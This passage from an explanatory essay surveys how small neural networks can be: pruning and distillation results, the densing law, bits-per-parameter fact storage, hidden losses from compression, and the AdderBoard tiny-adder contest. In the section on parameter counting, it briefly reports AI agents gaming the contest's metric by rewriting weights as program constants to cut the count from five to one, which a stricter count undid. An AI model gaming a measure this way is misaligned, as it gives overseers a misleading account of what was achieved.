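Starting from pruned weights and learning from a teacher both contribute to results like these. *SlimQwen* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the two effects separately while compressing Alibaba's Qwen3-Next from 80 to 23 billion parameters. The original model averaged 82.7 over eight benchmarks. A pruned model averaged 73.5 when its training loss included distillation and 70.0 with only the ordinary loss. A network of the same design, trained from random weights with distillation, averaged 61.7. At that training budget, starting from the pruned weights added about 12 points and distillation added 3.5.

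Removing many layers can do damage that distillation does not repair. Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth has half the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and was trained by distillation on about 94 billion tokens. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that the smaller model kept only 49% of the original's score on GSM8K and 34% on a programming test. The released model had not been fine-tuned afterward, so these scores may understate what it could do.

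The advantage of inheriting weights also shrinks with more training. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama-style model on 200 billion tokens, pruned it by half with several methods, and retrained it on 50 billion more, using the ordinary loss. They compared each result with a network of the same design trained from random weights, on either the same 50 billion tokens or all 250 billion. These are perplexities on WikiText-2:

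| What pruning removed (method) | Pruned, then 50B tokens | From scratch, 50B | From scratch, 250B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers (Minitron) | 9.41 | 10.77 | 9.01 |
| Hidden units (Minitron) | 9.01 | 11.17 | 8.69 |
| Hidden units and heads (FLAP) | 7.97 | 11.34 | 8.82 |
| Two of every four weights (Wanda) | 9.15 | 10.55 | 8.60 |
| Individual weights (Wanda) | 8.37 | 10.66 | 8.57 |

Pruned networks do much better than networks trained from scratch when both get 50 billion tokens. When the network trained from scratch gets 250 billion tokens, removing individual weights leads by only 0.02 nats, down from 0.24, and removing whole layers does worse than training from scratch. Xu and colleagues conclude that fine-grained pruning, unlike coarse pruning, transfers something that extra tokens can't replace. The table fits that conclusion only loosely, since FLAP removes large pieces and keeps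 a clear lead.

In the structured cases, training from scratch on all 250 billion tokens also took about 40% less computation than the whole pruning pipeline, because the network was small throughout. So at a 50% reduction, gradient descent can usually reach a comparable small network without starting from a larger one, given enough text. When about 81% of the network was removed, pruning's advantage nearly vanished even when the network trained from scratch got only as much training as the pruned one got in retraining.

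### Capability density

Much larger ratios come from comparing old models with new ones. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define a model's capability density by comparing it with a family of reference models:

1. Train reference models of 5 million to 800 million parameters, and fit how their loss on the answers to benchmark questions depends on size and data.
2. Use stronger models to fit an S-shaped curve that converts this loss into a benchmark score.
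3. Take the score of the model in question and work backwards to N_ref, the number of parameters a reference model trained on a trillion tokens would need for the same score.
4. Divide by the model's actual number of parameters N, which gives density = N_ref/N.

(Xiao and colleagues call N_ref the "effective parameter size". It measures performance, and has nothing to do with how much of its capacity a network uses.)

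A model with 65 billion parameters and a density of 0.1 performs like a reference model with 6.5 billion. At a density of 3, a model would need only about 2.2 billion parameters to get the same score, so the larger model's implied slack ratio is 30. Meta's first Llama models, from February 2023, had densities below 0.1, while Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B reached about 3 in 2024.

Across 29 open models, the highest density so far doubled roughly every three months. In an update covering 51 models up to April 2025, Tsinghua University, in *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. If the trend holds, a model that set the record m months ago has an implied slack ratio of

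2^(m/3.5)

which is about 11 after one year and 116 after two. One actual pair of models fits fairly well. MiniCPM-2.4B performed about as well as Mistral-7B, which came out four months earlier, and had about 35% as many parameters. The ratio was 2.9, and the formula gives 2.3.

The formula gives results that are hard to believe over longer periods. Llama-2-7B came out in July 2023, so by April 2025 six doublings would have reduced the size needed to match it to about 110 million parameters. Pruning gave a slack ratio of only 3.3 for this model at a moderate tolerance. The extrapolation assumes that the recipes for the dense models named above, which have billions of parameters, work equally well for much smaller networks. It also assumes that five benchmarks cover what Llama-2-7B can do. They don't cover factual recall well, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found almost no gain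 in recall per parameter over time.

Compression contributed little to this trend. Of the pruned or distilled models that Xiao and colleagues examined, only Gemma-2-9B was denser than the model it came from. Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and a 4-billion-parameter Minitron model were less dense than Llama-3.1-8B. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the compressed models were trained too little, and the more recent results above suggest that this is correct.

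### Falling sizes and falling prices

The price of AI has also dropped quickly, at a rate similar to the decline in model size, but price and size are different measures. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Under the densing law, the model size needed for a given level of performance falls about 11-fold a year.

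Xiao and colleagues report that the price of a million tokens from a model at least as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 to $0.075, or 267-fold, between December 2022 and August 2024. Density doubling every 3.5 months would account for only about a 52-fold drop over those 20 months. Better software for running models explains part of the remaining factor of five. Cheaper hardware and lower profit margins can also reduce prices. So can a mixture-of-experts design, which saves operations but not parameters, so a price drop doesn't show that the network got smaller.

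The best open model that fits in a given amount of memory has improved greatly, but its parameter count has also grown. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracks the best open model that fits on one 128-gigabyte laptop. Over two years, the best model's score on a general index rose from 10 to 47. The earliest model, Llama 3, had 70 billion parameters. The latest, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, has 284 billion and fits only because most of its weights take about 2 bits each.

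### What else changed between the models

Training data is the most obvious confounder when a new small model matches an old large one. Meta trained the first Llama models on up to 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, which it also filtered more carefully. Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the rise in density to more and better data.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide a useful check by holding training compute fixed instead of size. They used scores from about 7,000 models to estimate the highest score models typically reach at each level of compute. On four of six benchmarks, estimates from earlier models held up well for later ones. The attainable score at a given level of compute kept clearly rising only in mathematics.

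Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens. If reaching a given score takes about the same compute as before but far fewer parameters, the smaller models must be trained on far more tokens per parameter. This suggests that much of the densing trend comes from longer training, at least outside mathematics. The comparison is loose, since Zhang and colleagues studied fine-tuned models and Xiao and colleagues studied models before fine-tuning.

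A small model can also match a large one by reasoning for longer at run time. This cannot explain the original densing estimates, which exclude models trained to reason at length, but it complicates comparisons between current models. In Bercovich and colleagues' tests, NVIDIA's smaller Nemotron-3-Nano wrote 60% more text per answer than the compressed 75-billion-parameter model and scored ten points lower. The compressed model has 2.7 times as many active parameters as Nano, but because Nano wrote more, the compressed model did only about 1.7 times as much computation per answer.

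Tuning to benchmarks can also raise a small model's score without improving the model in general. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their density estimates are biased because some developers include benchmark-like material in training. The size of the bias is unclear. Zhang and colleagues found no clear evidence that leaked questions had inflated scores on a 2025 mathematics competition.

### Agreement with the teacher

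Two models with equal scores can compute different functions. If a student and its teacher each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, they may agree on every question, or one may be right and the other wrong on as many as 40. The student's size is therefore an upper bound on the size of the smallest network that scores as well as the teacher, but not on the size of the smallest network that computes the same function. The latter size is more relevant to whether gradient descent produced a wasteful implementation of the teacher's function.

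A better test compares the two models' probabilities on the same text, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* did for a model and its 4-bit version. Busbridge and colleagues measured this for distillation, and in every case the divergence between student and teacher grew as the teacher improved. Some students had a lower loss than their teachers, even though the fitted formula always puts the student's loss above the teacher's. In those cases the two models cannot have been computing the same function. The 3-billion-parameter Ministral model also clearly differs from its parent, since it is better at MATH and much worse at recalling facts.

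Students can nevertheless learn a surprising amount about how their teachers generalize. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the examples they used for distillation on MNIST. The student at first misclassified 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. After the researchers adjusted a single constant that had made the student answer "3" too rarely, it misclassified only 14. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher assigned to images of other digits.

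Some evidence suggests that pruned and distilled models also resemble their originals internally. The original Nemotron model has a small extra module that speeds up text generation by using the model's internal values to predict several tokens ahead. Bercovich and colleagues attached this module, unchanged, to the compressed model, and it predicted about as many tokens correctly as before. The compressed model's internal values must therefore still be fairly close to the original's. This is less surprising for a model that inherited most of its weights than it would be for a student that started from random ones.

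## What compressed networks lose, and how much size facts require

Suppose 2% of the images in a test belong to one rare class. A pruned network that gets all of them wrong loses at most two points of accuracy, and gains on other classes can hide that loss. So if rare cases count as part of the task, a slack ratio based on an average score may be too high. When the rare cases are facts, they can also be used to derive a lower bound on the minimal size.

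### Losses that an average hides

*What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker et al., 2019) found that pruning image classifiers changed overall accuracy little but disproportionately hurt performance on a few classes and on unusual or noisy images. The researchers trained a population of networks at each sparsity and recorded the label that each population most often gave to an image. They called the image a "pruning identified exemplar" if the pruned networks' most common label differed from the unpruned networks'. Comparing populations filters out much of the disagreement that any two training runs would show.

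Language models have many more rare cases. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) compressed three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters with 11 methods and tested them on PopQA, a set of factual questions grouped by how well known their subjects are. Under mild compression, such as 4-bit rounding or 30% sparsity, the compressed models got 22% to 35% of the questions that the originals had answered correctly wrong, even though standard scores suggested little damage. Their median confidence in these wrong answers was still about 0.4 to 0.6.

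Where total accuracy stayed level, the compressed model must have gained about as many correct answers as it lost. Some of these changes were probably between nearly tied guesses, since the original Llama model answered only 26% of the questions correctly. The changes still show that the two models compute noticeably different functions.

Evidence is mixed on whether compression affects rare facts most. Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ACE-Compression*, compared a Chinese test of broad academic knowledge with one about particular people and characters. Compressed models usually kept less of their knowledge about the people and characters. The gap was modest with 4-bit weights and wider at 50% sparsity. Wu and colleagues found the reverse on PopQA. Removing 5% of the layers eliminated 38% to 40% of the correct answers about well-known and moderately known subjects, but only 19% of those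 about obscure ones.

The PopQA comparison is cleaner because its questions differ mainly in how popular their subjects are. But a second dataset showed no consistent order, and correct answers about obscure subjects may include many easy guesses, such as inferring a person's country from their name. It seems safest to conclude that compression loses individual facts in ways that averages don't show, but not that the rarest facts are always lost first.

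Compression can also hurt performance on long tasks without hurting it on short ones. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (2025) reports that 4-bit rounding lowered accuracy by up to 23% on average across models when the input was 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. In other languages the drop could be five times as large as in English. Ning and colleagues found that compressed models often still followed single instructions but failed to satisfy every instruction in a prompt at once. Small errors compound over a long task. If accuracy at each step falls from 99% to 95%, the chance of getting ten steps right falls from about 90% to 60%.

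### Forgotten answers and demoted ones

A network that answers wrongly after pruning may still hold the information. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B the same questions with and without multiple-choice options. They kept the questions that the full model got right both ways, then removed half of its weights with the pruning method Wanda. For 39% of these questions in Swahili and 12% in English, the pruned model could still pick the right option but no longer produced the answer when given no options.

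In these cases, the first token of the correct answer had typically dropped from first to third or fourth in the model's ranking. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the full model answered "Around 1427" and the pruned one "the 15th century", though the first token of the original answer still ranked third. Across all languages, accuracy fell from 46.9% to 37.8% when the model always chose its most likely next token. But the share of questions for which at least one of ten sampled answers was right fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. Adding one worked example to the prompt cut the Swahili loss from 23.5 points to 5.5.

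Getting one of ten samples right is a lenient standard, since the user would still have to know which sample to believe. Smaller Qwen models also more often lost the ability to pick the right option. Still, much of the recall that pruning destroys seems repairable, which fits the earlier finding that correcting a small minority of weights recovers much of a pruned model's performance. A pruned network's failure to recall facts is therefore poor evidence of how many weights those facts need.

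### Why facts need space

A short rule for addition covers every possible sum, so a network that learns the rule needs no more weights for a million sums than for a thousand. But a network needs more weights to store more arbitrary facts, such as birth dates, because no rule gives a stranger's birth date from their name, and knowing one date does not help with the next.

Choosing one of D equally likely values takes log₂ D bits. A list of facts that takes F bits has 2ᶠ possible versions, and a network with N weights of b bits each has at most 2^(N × b) possible settings. To be able to store any version of the list, the network therefore needs

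N × b ≥ F

This argument covers every network of a given design, including untried ones, so it can rule out smaller networks, which failed pruning experiments cannot do. It assumes that the facts are arbitrary. If some facts help to predict others, or some values are more likely than others, F is smaller. For example, a founding year might have 500 plausible values rather than billions, but storing it would still take about 9 bits.

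### Measuring bits per parameter

To measure how much trained networks store, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented people and generated short biographies of them. They chose most of the attributes at random, so the information in each biography is known:

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.0 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.6 |
| University | 300 | 8.2 |
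| Field of study | 100 | 6.6 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.0 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.0 |
| Total | | 47.6 |

The biographies also give the city where each person works, but this adds no information because the employer determines the city. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reuses the test and reports the same total. Each name adds a few more bits, because the network must learn which of 160 million possible names occur. The largest dataset, with 20 million people, contains about a billion bits.

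They trained language models from random weights on these biographies, varying the number of people and the size of the model. From each model's accuracy, they calculated the fewest bits any system would need to reproduce the facts that well, then divided by the number of parameters. The result was about 2 bits per parameter, whatever the model's depth or width, provided that training presented each fact about 1,000 times. The wording usually varied between presentations, and the models could use the facts to answer questions, so they were doing more than reciting text.

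Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used strings of random tokens instead. They measured storage as

bits stored = bits in the data − bits needed to describe the data with the model's help

For example, a string of 64 tokens, each drawn from 2,048 options, contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If a trained model gives the string a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, a standard compression method using the model can describe it in about 100 bits, so the model has stored about 604 bits. As the dataset grew, the total stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

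Other experiments give different values. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 to 0.83 bits per parameter for small Transformers trained on random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00 bits per parameter for an adapter added to a language model, and treats this as a lower bound because the largest dataset gave the highest reading. The value depends on the data, the training and the counting method. Each figure measures what a particular training procedure stored, so a better procedure might store more.

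### A gap in bits

A language model with 7 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each takes up 112 billion bits. At 2 bits per parameter, it can hold 14 billion bits of facts, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain together. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can hold about 25 billion bits. The storage is therefore 4.4 to 8 times as large as the information it can hold.

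This gives an upper bound on a slack ratio, whereas compression experiments can give only lower bounds. If a model holds 14 billion bits of arbitrary facts, any network that recalls them all needs at least one-eighth of that model's storage. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded full models to 8 bits per weight without reducing what the models stored, so the ratio is at least 2. The slack ratio of such a model, measured in bits and with recall of the facts as the task, is therefore between 2 and 8.

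The bound constrains the number of parameters much less, because it limits only the product N × b. A network can have fewer weights with more bits each, and in pure mathematics a single weight with unlimited digits could hold every fact. With 16-bit weights, the bound would allow 875 million weights to store 14 billion bits. But every bit would then have to hold facts, leaving none for reading a question and looking up the answer, and nobody has shown how to train such a network.

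Trained networks seem to make little use of extra precision. When Morris and colleagues doubled it from 16 to 32 bits, capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Most of the gap between a network's size in bits and its capacity therefore reflects digits that hold no facts, which is also why moderate rounding was harmless. Capacity in both main experiments grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so if a network is already full of arbitrary facts, a version trained with half as many weights would hold only about half of them. The experiments therefore do not show that fewer parameters could store the same facts, although the information bound alone does not rule it out.

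A circuit that stores many facts can't be very small, but it may still need few operations per input, because recalling a fact takes only a small part of the weights. Allen-Zhu and Li tested mixture-of-experts models that use only 8.8% of their parameters on each token, and these stored only about 1.3 times less than ordinary models of the same total size.

### Recall per parameter over time

If facts take up space in a network, better training should not let a small model store as many of them as a large one. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li tests this on real models with 1,400 questions, mostly about obscure people, places and institutions. Li sorted the questions into seven levels of difficulty using six "landmark" models of increasing size. For example, a question belongs to the third level if the third landmark answers it correctly and the second does not.

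Li calibrated the test on 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, using 1,311 questions that had passed a check for ambiguity. Accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters, and size explained 91% of the variation in accuracy between models. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted accuracy better than active parameters (explaining 67% of the variation, against 41%), as the biography experiments would suggest.

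To look for progress over time, Li fitted

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × log₁₀(parameters) + β₂ × months

to 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. If the densing law held for these questions, accuracy at a fixed size would rise by 0.0129 a month, or about 15 percentage points a year. The fitted trend was 0.0013 a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0004 to 0.0033.

With β₁ at 0.149, the fitted trend implies that the model size needed for a given level of recall shrinks by a factor of about 1.3 a year, or 1.8 at the top of the interval. The densing law predicts a factor of 11. The data are therefore consistent with modest progress in storing facts, but not with progress close to that on other benchmarks. At a fixed size, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose by about 2 percentage points a month. Scores on SimpleQA, another test of factual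 recall, rose by only 0.03 points a month, though that comparison includes just ten models.

Li explains the difference by dividing a model's parameters into those for facts, those for procedures such as reasoning and following instructions, and those for language. Better training can find a more compact procedure that does the same job, but it cannot shorten an arbitrary fact, so the number of parameters needed to hold facts has a minimum that does not fall over time.

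### Testing the split

Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, independently reproduced an early version of the measurements behind this explanation and found two serious problems. The code rounded negative scores up to zero, contrary to the paper's description, and about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Fixing both problems lowered the estimated size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion to 1.5 trillion parameters. Li replied that the work was premature and could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The current version drops the penalty for wrong answers that had caused the scoring problem and removes many of the ambiguous questions.

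The flat time trend held in every test, including those that used separate baselines for each developer or removed the open landmark models, so it is much more trustworthy than the size estimates. The fit between size and accuracy deserves some caution because Li dropped questions that a smaller landmark model answered correctly and a larger one missed, which partly builds the relationship into the test.

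A flat trend in correct answers could also have causes other than a limit on storage. Newer models may refuse more often when unsure, and the test counts a refusal as a failure. Claude Opus scores fell from version 4.6 to 4.8 as refusals rose, which Li attributes to caution rather than lost knowledge. Developers may have little reason to train models on obscure facts that the models can look up. The score also depends on more than storage. Letting a model reason before answering raised it by 17 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but by only 2 on average. Longer reasoning at run time may also explain some of the gains on GPQA.

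Compression audits seem at first to contradict the split. In *UniComp*, Von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) used Wanda to remove half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B. The model kept 84% of its score on knowledge tests but only 40% on reasoning tests, which they call a knowledge bias. If facts are the part that cannot be compressed, the knowledge score should have fallen more than the reasoning score.

Much of that difference comes from the tests. The knowledge tests are multiple choice, so a model can score points by guessing, and several of them measure common sense rather than stored facts. On MMLU, an exam test, Llama's score fell from 61.4% to 40.6%. Guessing gives 25%, so the pruned model kept about 43% of its advantage over guessing. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, where guessing hardly helps, it kept 25% of its score. The same calculation for Qwen-2.5-7B gives almost the same result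 on both tests, 90% on MMLU and 87% on GSM8K. Multiple-choice tests also hide failures of recall, as the Azores example shows, and small errors grow over long calculations.

The models in this audit were also not retrained after pruning, so the results are poor evidence of how few weights either ability needs. Von Rad and colleagues improved the reasoning scores of pruned models by up to 50% just by using reasoning examples to choose which weights to delete, so part of the damage came from the choice of sample text.

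The evidence for the split is stronger where researchers compared recall of facts directly with the use of information in the prompt. Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, reduced model size both by pruning and by training smaller models. Reductions of more than 30% clearly hurt recall of facts from training, while reductions of 60% to 70% largely preserved the ability to find answers in a supplied text or to learn a pattern from examples. Because the two methods agreed, a quirk of pruning is an unlikely explanation. *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (2025) likewise found, for compressed versions of DeepSeek-R1, that the number of weights affected memorized knowledge more than reasoning. Mistral's small distilled models also matched their parent on mathematics but not on factual recall.

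The split between facts and procedures seems to hold for what smaller networks can learn, but not for what pruning damages first. The boundary is also not sharp, since solving a chemistry problem takes both. No one yet knows how small a network could be while keeping today's reasoning ability.

### Whether models fill their storage

The upper bound of 8 applies to a network that holds 2 bits of facts per parameter. Ordinary language models may hold much less, which would leave more room for compression. Allen-Zhu and Li measured about 1 bit per parameter when each biography appeared 100 times in training instead of 1,000. At that rate, a 7-billion-parameter model holds 7 billion bits of facts, and the bound on its slack ratio in bits rises to 16.

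Useless text in the training data further reduces how many useful facts a model stores. With seven junk tokens for every useful one, storage of useful facts fell 20-fold when each fact was presented 100 times, but only 1.3-fold when each was presented 1,000 times. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced the 20-fold loss to twofold, so the models had the capacity but were not using it for useful facts. Web text contains plenty of junk and many facts that appear only a few times, so ordinary models are unlikely to reach 2 bits of useful facts per parameter.

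However, space that holds no useful facts may still hold other information. Morris and colleagues trained models on real text and found that they memorized individual passages until their capacity was full. With more data, the models memorized less of each passage and relied more on patterns that many passages share. Current models are trained on far more text than they could memorize. Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens take up about 7 terabytes, while its 8-billion-parameter version takes up 32 gigabytes at 32 bits per weight. These models may well use most of their capacity, but for a mixture of facts, general patterns and fragments of text that nobody has managed to separate.

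Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding the weights of a model filled to capacity with facts to 4 bits each cut its capacity from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7. Large commercial models lose almost nothing on standard benchmarks at about the same precision. Newer rounding methods may explain part of the difference, and so may benchmarks that miss lost facts, as the PopQA results suggest. If these two explanations don't account for all of it, the commercial models hold fewer facts per weight than they could store.

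## Tasks where a very small solution is known

Addition and some simple formal languages follow short rules, so a person or a program can set the weights of a tiny network directly. Researchers can then compare its size with that of trained networks. The tiny network's size is still only an upper bound on the minimal size, but it is usually a much tighter bound than pruning provides. Nobody can write a minimal language model by hand in this way, because nobody knows everything that a language model computes.

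### A contest to build the smallest adder

In early 2026 the researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos asked two AI coding agents to train the smallest possible Transformer that adds two 10-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. Claude Code produced a network with 6,080 parameters, and Codex produced one with 1,644. He then opened the task to everyone as a contest called AdderBoard. Entries must use attention and write the sum one digit at a time, and the code that runs them must contain no arithmetic of its own. A script tests each entry on 10,000 random pairs and ten edge cases.

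The contest ranks trained networks separately from hand-built ones. By April 2026, the smallest trained entry on the leaderboard had 62 parameters and the smallest hand-built one had 10. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) reported a trained network with 57. In October, *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) reported a new hand-built record, a 5-parameter adder that an AI agent designed in eight minutes for $1.05. All four networks got every test sum right.

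| Trained network | Parameters | Ratio to 10 | Ratio to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, first attempt | 6,080 | 608 | 1,216 |
| Codex, first attempt | 1,644 | 164 | 329 |
| Smallest on the April leaderboard | 62 | 6.2 | 12.4 |
| MicroAdder | 57 | 5.7 | 11.4 |

These are lower bounds on the slack ratio with no loss of accuracy, and they are much larger than compression alone would have given. One contestant used the singular value decomposition to shrink a trained 311-parameter network to 275 parameters, which gives a lower bound of 1.13. The 5-parameter adder raises the bound for the same network to 62.

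Several contestants had also noticed that accuracy dropped sharply below about 800 parameters. Later entries trained successfully with fewer than a tenth as many, so the limit came from the earlier contestants' methods, as with the sparsity wall in language models.

### How five numbers can add

An adder has to line up matching digits, add each pair and carry. Ganesan's network represents numbers with the ones digit first and pads each with a zero, so the first number fills positions 0 to 10, the second fills positions 11 to 21, and the sum starts at position 22. The positional encoding repeats every 11 positions, so each pair of matching digits has the same encoding as the corresponding digit of the sum.

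To write the next digit, the network takes four steps:

1. One attention head finds the pair of digits for the place it is about to write and averages them. Multiplying by 2 gives their sum.
2. A second head looks at the place just written. From the pair there, which adds up to s, and the digit o that the network wrote under it, the network computes (s − o)/3.
3. If that place produced a carry, s − o is 10, or 9 if a carry had also come in. Otherwise it is 0 or −1. A gate with its threshold at 1.5 therefore turns (s − o)/3 into a carry of 1 or 0.
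4. Each candidate digit k gets the score cos(2π(sum + carry − k)/10). The cosine repeats every 10, so the highest score goes to the last digit of the total.

To add 47 and 85, the network starts in the ones place, where 7 + 5 = 12, and writes 2. Since 12 − 2 = 10, it carries 1. In the tens place, 4 + 8 + 1 = 13, so it writes 3. Without the carried 1, the tens digits add up to 12, and 12 − 3 = 9, so the network carries again and writes 1 in the hundreds place. The answer, read in the usual order, is 132.

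The five parameters are the spacing between digits (2π/10), the sharpness of attention, the sharpness of the gate, the gate's threshold and the factor of 2.

### What the parameter count leaves out

Much of the solution is in parts of the network that AdderBoard doesn't count, including the cosine, the repeating position code and the choice of which position each head attends to. The contest excludes fixed position codes and counts a weight once however many times the network reuses it. Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* describes a rival contest that also counts frozen parameters and most stored constants. Counting MicroAdder's ten frozen numbers along with its 57 trained ones would bring its total to 67.

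The boundary between a weight and a constant is easy to exploit. After the 5-parameter result, agents in Ganesan's system lowered the count to one within minutes by rewriting four weights as constants in the program. A stricter count restored the total to five. *TinyAdder*, a hand-built entry with 36 parameters, also has a version with nine distinct numbers, which its author admitted was pushing the rules.

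Counts of distinct parameters are a poor guide to circuit size, because reusing a weight reduces the number of parameters but not the amount of computation. MicroAdder uses one block of ten weights for three different purposes and generates its whole table of digit vectors from three numbers. If every reused or generated weight is counted separately, it has about 150 weights. A layer with the dimensions of the 10-parameter hand-built network can hold about 50. The ratio is then roughly 3, compared with 5.7 for distinct parameters.

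The networks also differ in precision. In TinyAdder, the attention weight on each digit falls tenfold with every step of distance, so attention adds the ones, tens, hundreds and so on into a single large number. A 32-bit floating-point number is accurate to only about seven decimal digits, too few for an 11-digit sum, so the network uses 64-bit numbers. At that precision, 36 numbers take up more storage than 57 numbers at 32 bits.

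### What gradient descent contributed

People and coding agents found the small architectures, and gradient descent only set the weights. Zarechnev, working with Claude, started from another contestant's 242-parameter design and reduced it to 57 parameters in twelve steps. At each step, they added a restriction, such as sharing a set of weights or fixing the position codes, and trained the network again from random weights.

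The trained weights often indicated which parameters could be removed. In the 75-parameter network, the digit vectors lay on an ellipse whose axes differed by only 0.5%, so Zarechnev made it a circle, which removed one parameter. In the 74-parameter network, one row of the attention weights was close to zero, and dropping it removed three more. In both cases, gradient descent had left the extra capacity almost unused, so the network's effective size was smaller than its parameter count.

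Other savings were not visible in the trained weights. Two matrices had a cosine similarity of −0.30 when trained separately, but training with a single matrix for both jobs led to a different solution that worked equally well. The 57-parameter network also seems to handle carries differently from its larger predecessors, so it is not simply a trimmed version of them.

Failed attempts to shrink a network were weak evidence of how small it could be. Sharing the normalization weights ruined accuracy when the network's internal vectors had six entries but worked when they had five. Training also failed when the feedforward part had only one hidden unit, and Zarechnev concluded that detecting carries requires two. The 5-parameter adder detects carries with one gate, though this is a different kind of unit.

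The training data also needed adjusting. A carry passes through a place only if the two digits there add to 9, which happens one time in ten, so random sums rarely contain long chains of carries. Zarechnev filled the early training data with such chains and phased them out on a fixed schedule. All three random starts then succeeded at 74 parameters, whereas a weaker version of this method had succeeded at 75 from about one start in ten.

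Zarechnev estimates that a learned solution needs 1.43 times as many parameters as a hand-built one, based on 57 parameters for the learned solution and a minimum of 40 for hand-built networks. Later hand-built entries use fewer than 40, which raises the factor to 5.7 or 11.4. Some of the increase comes from more favorable architectures rather than a failure of gradient descent. A fairer test would train the 5-parameter design from random values, but the contest results don't establish whether that would work.

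In *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, Ziming Liu gives two reasons why training needs extra parameters. Liu sketched an adder with about ten parameters, based on short convolutions instead of attention. It needs three weights in the ratio 1:10:100, which are hard to learn, and five ReLU units, some of which may get stuck at zero with unlucky starting weights. The network Liu trained had 181 parameters. The sketched adder would also be less accurate than the AdderBoard networks. Liu estimates 99.5% accuracy, apparently per digit, which would make about 4% of whole sums wrong.

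### Exact networks for formal languages

AdderBoard compares networks with different architectures. A cleaner test keeps the architecture fixed and compares trained weights with weights set by hand. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) does this for the language aⁿbⁿ, in which each string is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. The network reads a string one symbol at a time and predicts the next. To get every prediction right once the b's begin, it must have counted the a's.

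Their network is an LSTM, a recurrent network with a memory that it updates at every step:

new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × new value

The gates are numbers between 0 and 1. Lan and colleagues set both to almost exactly 1 and made the new value +1 for an a and −1 for a b. One memory cell then holds the number of a's minus the number of b's, and the string should end when this count reaches zero. This "golden" network is correct for strings of any length. Only 16 of the 96 weights in its LSTM layer are nonzero.

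The researchers also trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 configurations, varying the amount of data, the penalties on weights and other settings. The best network correctly predicted 77.3% of the predictable steps on strings with n up to 1,500. They had selected it for its performance on strings up to n = 71, and it first failed at n = 73. One of its memory cells worked as a counter, so training had found roughly the right method, but the cell counted slightly inaccurately.

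The LSTM layer has a slack ratio of about 6 when counted in nonzero weights, assuming training left few weights at exactly zero. The smaller solution also performs better on long strings.

To find out whether training could have preferred the golden network, Lan and colleagues scored both networks under several objectives. An L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, and an L2 penalty to the sum of their squares, as in weight decay. These are the lowest scores they found near each network, with the penalties multiplied by 0.1:

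| Objective (lower is better) | Golden network | Best trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss only | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| Prediction loss plus L1 | 250 | 16.7 |
| Prediction loss plus L2 | 37,200 | 42.3 |
| Description length | 3,920 | 5,880 |

The two networks predict the training strings equally well, so the one with the smaller penalty has the lower total loss. Under both L1 and L2, that is the worse network. The golden network has few nonzero weights, but it needs large ones to hold its gates at 1. One weight of 127 adds 16,129 to the sum of squares. A network with smaller weights would still count fairly accurately over short strings, so the gap between the penalties is partly due to the decision to make the golden network exact.

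Description length, the only objective that favored the golden network, is the number of bits needed to encode the network plus the number needed to encode the data using the network. Lan and colleagues write each weight as a fraction, so simple fractions take fewer bits. In their code, 1/10 takes about 13 bits, while 0.02234 (1117/50,000) takes 57, even though it is smaller.

Their search covered only random two-dimensional slices of the weight space around each network. Better solutions under L1 or L2 could exist elsewhere.

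### Training that starts from the exact solution

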